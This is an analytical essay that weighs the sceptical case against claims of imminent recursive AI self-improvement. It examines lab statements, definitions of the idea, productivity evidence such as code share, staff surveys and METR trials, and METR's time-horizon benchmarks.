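# The sceptical case against claims of imminent self-improving AI

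## What the laboratories claim and what sceptics dispute

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build better successors, which then do the same, with little human input. For most of its history, the idea was a thought experiment. In 2026 several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, began to describe it as near. Critics, including computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, replied that the evidence shows useful tools but no self-sustaining process.

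Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its case in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published on 4 June 2026. They wrote that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and that with enough computing power this trend leads to a system that can design and develop its own successor. They added that this had not happened and was "not inevitable", but that it could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". They relied heavily on internal figures, such as the share of code merged at the company that Claude wrote, which they put at more than 80%. They also asked for an option to slow AI development, a request some critics read as business strategy.

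Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* appeared within a day. In it, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that more AI-written code suggests a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". He expected AI to keep progressing and left open whether the pace would rise. Neither side disputed that Claude writes a great deal of code, and neither thought that RSI had arrived, but they disagreed about what Claude's coding implies.

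Other statements from the labs were bolder. A month earlier, Clark had estimated in *Automating AI Research* at least a 60% chance that AI R&D, the research and engineering that improves AI models, would run without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in current systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that OpenAI had already described RSI in December 2025 as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

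### How the idea changed

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) begins with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The phrase now refers to the runaway growth in capability that recursive self-improvement would cause if each round came faster than the last. Good's argument starts from the very strong premise that a machine already far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.

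Yampolskiy (2015) quotes a related idea from John von Neumann alongside Good's in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Von Neumann supposed that a machine that builds machines produces degenerate copies if it is below some critical level of complexity, but can build one more complex than itself if it is above that level. Much of the present argument is about whether AI development has such a threshold, and which side of it the labs are now on.

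Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the term recursive self-improvement (RSI), required less of the initial system than Good did. In 2007 he defined a "seed AI" as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". It need not surpass anyone at first, although Yudkowsky expected true RSI only once it had achieved significant general intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher who rejects the explosion hypothesis, summarised its premise as a first seed AI, slightly better than humans at general problem-solving, that starts designing better AIs and immediately leaves human intelligence behind. Yudkowsky discussed that summary in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he addressed only whether Chollet's arguments were valid and did not try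 to make the full case for an explosion.

Yampolskiy distinguished recursive self-improvement (RSI) from ordinary self-improvement. A recursive system must improve its ability to improve itself, so adding memory does not count. Neither does a program that speeds up other programs and then runs on its own code. Such a program might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. Yampolskiy called a loop that includes human scientists "indirect" RSI, which is a fair description of a frontier lab in 2026, but doubted that "self-improvement" was the right word for it while the scientists themselves stayed the same.

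Common usage has since dropped most of these conditions. The software developer Simon Willison labels posts on the subject with the definition "when AI systems help train their successors" (Willison, 2026). By that standard RSI is several years old, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), since engineers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. The same article, by Associated Press reporters, notes that some companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others count only fully autonomous work. Anthropic's figure from that September falls between the two. It said Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude completed most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

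The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) covers a wide range, and a company that announces it could mean either extreme. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described the range in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML. At one end, a language model proposes many small changes to a training setup, a program tests them, and the ones that work stay in. Narayanan called that "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning automatic tuning of a model's settings, which researchers have done for years. At the other end, an AI system replaces the creativity of the entire community of AI researchers, hundreds of thousands of people worldwide.

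### Three claims under one name

The loose usage runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that AI gives the people who build it a productivity gain, meaning they do the same kind of work faster or more cheaply. The usual measure is uplift, which is how many times as much a person or team accomplishes with AI as without it. Hardly anyone in the debate denies that some uplift exists, but its size is in dispute.

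A stronger claim is that AI speeds up AI progress, so that better models arrive sooner. This does not follow from the first claim, because the work may contain a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Anthropic reported that human review of code became a bottleneck at the company as Claude produced more of it.

An explosion requires each new model to raise the pace of progress again, by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. If AI doubled the pace only once, ten years of advances would take five. That would be a very large change, but the pace would then stay at that new level.

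Simple mathematics shows how much depends on that last condition. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) used it to dispute Good's word "unquestionably". If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after a time *T* it has grown roughly as *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line. Machines would keep designing better machines forever without an explosion. If the rate is proportional to intelligence itself, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. The doublings come closer and closer together only if the rate rises more steeply than that. Economists and forecasters summarise the question with the returns parameter *r*. Self-improvement speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. According to the Princeton post, designing machines plausibly resembles chess, where returns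 diminish, though nobody can know for sure.

Anthropic's essay moves between the second claim and the third. Favaro and Clark argued that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, the evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because each researcher now steers far more work than before. Steering more work multiplies a researcher's output, but the gain compounds only if the resulting model increases that multiplier further. The number of tasks a researcher can direct today is not evidence that it does.

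### From code to a changed economy

To get from AI-written code to a transformed world, the labs' case needs roughly seven inferences:

1. More code means more useful work. Lines of code can multiply without a matching gain in what the code achieves.
2. High test scores mean real capability. A widely cited measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. Many tests consist of verifiable tasks, whose results a program can score automatically, and much real work is not like that.
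3. Agents can do research as well as its engineering. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps by itself, running code and using tools. Carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified is only part of a researcher's job.
4. AI can supply the new ideas. This calls for research taste, the judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing.
5. Faster work inside a lab yields faster progress in models. Computing power, for one, may be the bottleneck.
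6. The gains compound, with *r* above 1.
7. Better models quickly change the economy. Transformative AI, in the usual sense, means change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and that depends on firms, laws and physical processes as well as on models.

Some of these inferences can hold even if others fail. Clark thinks that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas and may not need to. He says the field advances mostly by scaling a system up, finding what breaks and fixing it, so AI could still improve itself if the fourth inference failed, only more slowly. The seventh can also hold without the sixth. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if models stay at their mid-2026 level.

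Anthropic's forecast does not depend on the whole list either. Favaro and Clark described three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, AI development becomes substantially automated, but humans still set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems begin to build their successors themselves. Favaro and Clark considered the second the most likely. Full RSI, the subject of their essay's title, is therefore not the outcome they most expect, and a critic who refutes only full RSI has not refuted their central forecast.

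### What each sceptic denies

Most of the people called "sceptics" accept much of the labs' case, so the label describes them poorly. It is more useful to ask at what point each of them stops agreeing.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt the technology itself. In the years up to 2025, both argued that large language models, on which the frontier labs have built their products, lack a dependable model of the world, and that making them larger would not give them one. If that is right, the case for imminent self-improvement fails at an early step, either real capability or new ideas, although some other kind of AI might still improve itself one day. Any version of this view that denies what models can do now is highly vulnerable to new results. According to Clark, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, rose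 from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026.

Nathan Lambert trains language models, formerly at the Allen Institute for AI and now as head of the non-profit Trillium Labs. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he granted that models already improve themselves and that coding agents have transformed his field, but denied that these improvements compound. RSI requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, with each round bringing larger gains than the last and no loss of efficiency. Lambert expects friction to prevent these conditions from being met, because agents repeat one another's work and people still have to direct them and decide who gets computing resources. Progress would then look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He still expects "socially destabilizing" changes within a few years.

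Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist usually counted among the technology optimists, agrees in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI is helping to improve itself, but sees no sign yet of acceleration. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the data are poor. Because his claim is about a measured quantity, better measurements could overturn it.

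Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor mainly doubt that AI will transform the economy and society quickly. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told the ICML audience in July 2026, and their framework, "AI as normal technology", compares AI with the industrial revolution. They expect the transformation to take decades because organisations must rebuild themselves around a new technology to get its full benefit, which took factories about 40 years with electricity. Narayanan takes the labs' goal of RSI seriously and thinks that near-term RSI could greatly improve speed and efficiency, which are verifiable, unlike creativity. He objects more strongly to the assumption that RSI would also bring humanlike AI or superintelligence, since he regards the three as dimensions of progress that don't imply one another. In Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Séb Krier similarly argues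 that the models will get better, but that this may do less than people assume to remove many of the barriers to wider social and economic effects.

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, has a less clear position. Scientific American quoted a post in which he said the big AI companies were all jumping on an RSI "hype train". Someone with any of the views above could make that complaint about how companies talk.

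### What 25 researchers said

Public essays come from people with a position to defend. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) tried to find out what researchers think when they can speak anonymously. They interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were in academia and five worked at other companies or non-profits. The interviewers found seven participants through published papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and referrals.

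Field and colleagues counted only two participants who clearly dismissed the premise that AI could achieve RSI (elsewhere in the paper the count is one), and 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described much the same route, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of the research, and finally runs whole research cycles. Yet 16 of the interviews also contained technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of those fifteen said the difficulty lies in telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily generate ideas.

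Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher rejected the "all or nothing view" and expected gradual change. Participants also offered reasons for the disagreement. Lab researchers said they had seen first-hand that earlier objections turned out to be false. An academic said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants noted that labs have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors, and some lab researchers conceded that the people who join labs are those who already believe.

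The study is better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. Recruiting through papers on RSI and contacts from an AI safety training programme probably favoured people who take the idea seriously. Only one author coded the themes, and Claude sorted the participants into the categories behind the charts. Some totals are also hard to reconcile. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expect labs to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use, but in the body of the paper, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expect this. The interviews are also old by the standards of this field. Participants spoke of systems that could handle software tasks of one or two hours, and by the following June Anthropic was citing twelve-hour tasks.

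## What code counts and staff surveys say about productivity

The labs' case begins with code. Anthropic gave three internal figures in its June essay. Claude's share of merged code was more than 80% as of May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Outsiders cannot check these figures, but there is little reason to doubt the counts of code. The dispute is over how much of a productivity gain these figures imply, and serious estimates range from about 1.5 times to 4 times.

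### Claude's share of the code

Anthropic attributed 80% of the lines in its production codebase to Claude, up from low single digits before February 2025, when it released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code. The company considers 80% conservative, because its attribution method has gaps and because other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code.

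None of this measures time saved. Suppose an engineer spent half the week writing code, and Claude took over all of it without needing any human time. The same work would then take half as long, a twofold gain, even though Claude wrote 100% of the code. The real gain would be smaller because the engineer has to write instructions, wait for results and review them.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a related argument in 2025. He guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate "lots of very low value code". A reader of the Redwood Research blog objected that developers at good companies answer for the quality of what they merge, so for Greenblatt to be right, merged code would have to have become much worse. The objection is fair if "low value" means buggy.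 Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026. But correct, well-written code can also be low value if hardly anyone needed what it does.

### Eight times as many lines

Anthropic itself wrote that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It added that it does not reward people for the number of lines they write. That removes one motive for padding, but an AI model can still write long-winded code.

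Anthropic also reported that people use Claude for work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise". In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. Even if that is right, nobody was going to spend four years on those errors, so the company did not gain four years of an engineer's ordinary work.

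*Formal Uplift*, which Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) wrote for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, gave this problem a mathematical form. A researcher might need a full eight-hour day to do one data analysis without AI. With AI, she finishes it in four hours and spends the other four building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 36 hours by hand. She is twice as fast at her old work, but 5.5 times as fast at her new mix of work, which would have taken 44 hours without AI. The gain in value is at least twofold, because she could have done two analyses that day but preferred to build the dashboard. It is at most 5.5-fold, because with 44 hours and no AI she could have done the same work or chosen something better.

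Uplift on old tasks is therefore a lower bound on the gain in value, and uplift on new tasks is an upper bound, and the two can be far apart. Cunningham and Whitfill call tasks like the dashboard "Cadillac tasks", luxuries that people take up only once they can do them quickly. These bounds assume that people choose their tasks for their value, which is doubtful if working with AI is more fun.

Large time savings on particular tasks can also amount to a much smaller gain across all work. METR (2026) discussed an estimate in which Claude cuts the time such tasks take by 80%, a fivefold speed-up, but the implied gain in output is only about 17% because the formula gives those tasks a weight of 0.11. METR thought even 17% was probably too high.

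### What Anthropic's researchers estimated

In its March poll, Anthropic avoided part of this problem by asking staff about output "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless", which is close to asking about old tasks. It still expected the true uplift to be "somewhat lower" than 4, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

Anthropic first published the estimate in April, in the system card for Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks. It reported an average of about 4 and said it took the number seriously, but it put the resulting gain in the overall pace of AI progress below 2, because progress also needs computing power. Anthropic also checked several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought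 or different from what they had thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complained that nobody outside the company could tell what the 4 measured. It could mean that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI. Or it could mean only that staff would need four times as long to repeat last week's work without AI, a much weaker claim. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the stronger quantity was about 1.55. If it were really 4, he said, he would expect automated coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. Anthropic's June essay later gave the sample size and described the question, but it did not settle which quantity respondents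 had in mind.

### OpenAI's count of agent use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, has more data on how researchers use AI but no estimate of uplift. By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI per day at OpenAI's prices for outside customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. AI agents' total running time was below the staff's total working time until June, but by August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

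These figures measure what goes into research. An agent that runs for eight hours may produce a result, repeat another agent's work or fail. Spending can also jump for reasons unrelated to output. Willison saw in OpenAI's chart that median spending rose from roughly $150 per day in July to about $600 in late August, and guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers are very unlikely to have become four times as productive in those few weeks. OpenAI had earlier found that the research department's median use of its coding agent, measured by the amount of text the agent generated, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The Next Web pointed out that the company had not said whether it encourages employees to use its own product.

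Some of the September evidence comes closer to measuring results. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown considerably. Fewer researchers asked for technical help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours. Agents succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them. But over six months, humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what agents did.

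OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also called the activity data "hard to interpret" and expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these metrics. The decline in requests for help is probably the most persuasive evidence, since it reflects a real obstacle that researchers no longer bring to their colleagues, but it does not measure how much faster they work.

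### A trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

A randomised trial can avoid many of these difficulties by comparing the same kind of task with and without AI. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 experienced developers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained more than a million lines of code.

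The developers completed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features that took about two hours each. They described every task in advance and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could pick any tool, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

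Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects extremely well. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

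With AI, the developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of work they had forecast, but they also took longer to finish. Anyone who counted lines per hour worked would therefore have reported a gain of roughly a quarter, even though the developers had slowed down. This result bears directly on Anthropic's eightfold figure.

The slowdown result is now out of date. It concerned early-2025 models and developers who knew their code unusually well, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to other settings or to later AI. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake. The same developer had held back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. The gap of almost 40 percentage points between the effect developers perceived and the effect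 METR measured is more relevant today, because so much of the later evidence is self-reported.

### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals included zero.

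By then METR no longer trusted its method. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which the coin flip ruled out AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. People who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, could not say how long a task had taken them.

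Most of these problems would hide gains from AI, so METR considered its estimates a likely lower bound. It believed that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster. This seems right. Developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but developers in the first trial also valued a tool that was slowing them down. Sceptics can no longer cite the 19% slowdown as a description of current tools, but the labs have no trial to cite that shows a large speed-up.

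### What better surveys find

As experiments became harder, METR turned to a more careful survey. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately about speed and value, meaning what they, their team or their managers would find valuable. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. This difference matters because much of the talk about productivity concerns speed.

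Even the value figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they learned caution from the 2025 trial or because they are overreacting to it. Respondents also estimated that they had a 1.3-fold gain in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown, although in different people. METR used a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied.

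Surveys can also make AI look weaker than it is. Early in 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The company relied mainly on their answers to argue that the model could not automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found serious faults in this survey, which is separate from the 130-person poll on output.

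The lowest answer on Anthropic's survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers anything from zero to almost even odds. Anthropic told respondents in the title and introduction that it would use the survey to rule out a dangerous level of capability. Five people gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up only with them. It then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately, citing its own trials. It still agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

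Anthropic's staff surveys may therefore overstate personal output and understate a model's ability to replace a colleague. A sceptic who dismisses the fourfold estimate because self-reports are unreliable should not rely on the same company's finding that its staff did not think Claude could do their jobs.

### The argument from "8 ≈ e²"

In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate uplift without using self-reports (Kwa, 2026). He argued that the eightfold increase in code implies an uplift of more than 2 for Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is comparable to earlier code. He stressed that this was his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed.

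He began with a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function. A researcher's output *Y* depends on the amount of code *C* and the amount of everything else *N*, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. He then assumed that AI gives no help at all with the other work, so *N* stays the same while *C* grows eightfold. The uplift *U* is then

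U = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The obvious objection is that extra code may be of little use without more of everything else. Cobb–Douglas builds in one answer to this, so Kwa used a more general formula with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, code and other work are complements, and extra code soon loses its value unless the rest keeps up. If σ is above 1, code can replace other work. Nobody knows the value of σ for AI research, so it seems unclear how much extra code helps.

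It does not, because Anthropic reported how much code people produced and not how much faster they could write it. If code were a poor substitute for other work, researchers would spend less time on it as it got faster, and only an enormous speed-up could still yield eight times the code. If it were a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speed-up would be enough. Kwa calculated what each case implies:

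| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The close agreement is partly a coincidence. If *M* is the growth in code, then near σ = 1 the effect of a change in σ on uplift is proportional to −ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2, which is zero when *M* = e² ≈ 7.39. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase, so the effect is almost zero. With a thirtyfold increase, the estimated uplift would depend heavily on σ.

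The same reasoning counts against the strictest form of the sceptics' bottleneck argument, at least within one person's working day. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding could only double the other work, even if coding became instantaneous. The researcher would then need only twice as much code, not eight times as much.

Kwa then dropped the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. If it helps much less with high-stakes code, where mistakes are costly, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. He also considered factors that could bring it below 2, such as verbosity. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers with usable data added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task with AI. With the middle estimate of 1.83, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4, and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.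 Kwa thought verbosity could not explain much more than a factor of two, because code per person more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when Claude was already writing most of it.

Alternatively, much of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa gave examples from METR, where colleagues had built a tool to visualise the dependencies between a project's tasks and had redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. People may also spend more time coding simply because they enjoy it, in which case the amount of code no longer reflects how much they need it. This is the argument's weakest point, because the calculation assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done.

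The result also depends on β, which Kwa held fixed for simplicity. For a researcher who used to spend a third of their time coding, the basic formula gives a gain of 2, the cube root of 8. Correcting for verbosity lowers this to about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess. Any help from AI with work other than coding would raise the figure, and a gain of 1.3 there would lift the basic estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

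Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. A range of 1.5 to 2.5 seems more reasonable, because the corrections easily reach 2 and little is known about the value of the extra code. Even that would be a large productivity gain, and anyone who puts it much lower has to explain why Anthropic's engineers merge so much code of so little value. The company could narrow the range by publishing what share of their time its researchers now spend coding and how much longer Claude's code is than a human's for the same function.

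## What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI models. A program usually scores the results, so benchmarks, unlike most productivity estimates, don't rely on self-reports. But they measure only the chosen tasks, and the labs' case depends on high scores meaning that a model can do real work. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's time-horizon chart with convincing many people that AI is advancing exponentially.

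### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original suite had 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest were questions such as which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A 56-minute task asked for a program to convert data between two formats, after working out the rules from examples. The longest took about 30 hours.
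2. Time skilled people on them. For the longer tasks METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and paid bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, it is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, which is 60 minutes.
3. Run each model about eight times on every task. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and where scores are graded, a pass means matching human performance.
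4. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That is the model's time horizon.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time for the task. The fit chooses *h* and β for each model, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half whatever the value of β, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

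Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1/4, a factor of 16, while the tasks become 16 times as long. β is therefore 1, and the odds equal *h*/*t*. Since the odds are 4 at 15 minutes, the model's time horizon, *h*, is one hour. Real results never lie exactly on such a curve, so the fitting procedure finds the closest one.

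The invented model is close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and about 15 minutes at 80%.

### The trend up to November 2026

Between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks, gave a doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023. The horizon rose from nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

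METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept its original doubling time of seven months, it would have grown from 59 minutes in February 2025 to only about eight hours by November 2026.

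Even well-informed forecasters expected slower progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March Cotra (2026) had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The models improved faster than METR could write hard tasks for them. *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. The latest models could already do all but a few of the tasks in the suite. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite contains much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, although the lengths of the new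 tasks are partly estimates.

### Uncertain levels and a steadier slope

Any single time-horizon estimate is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and from about 5 hours to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When a model passes most of the long tasks, the point where its success curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of results.

The human completion times add to the uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts,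 which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that affects all models alike moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that would change the slope.

It is less clear how much improvement a doubling of the time horizon represents. Nguyen and Fithian did not assume a fixed relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024. It cannot explain the growth since Claude 3.7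 Sonnet, which was already past that range, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of extra capability, in the way that a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of extra heat. An exponential curve of time horizons is therefore not an exponential curve of capability. The argument applies equally to sceptics who say that progress has hit a wall, since they have no better scale for measuring capability.

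### How people misread the chart

In January 2026 one of the 2025 paper's main authors published a list of common misreadings through METR. The author still believed the core results, but thought that many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support. The main corrections were these:

- A time horizon is not how long an AI system can work alone. It is the amount of human labour that the system can replace half the time, and the system is usually much faster than the human.
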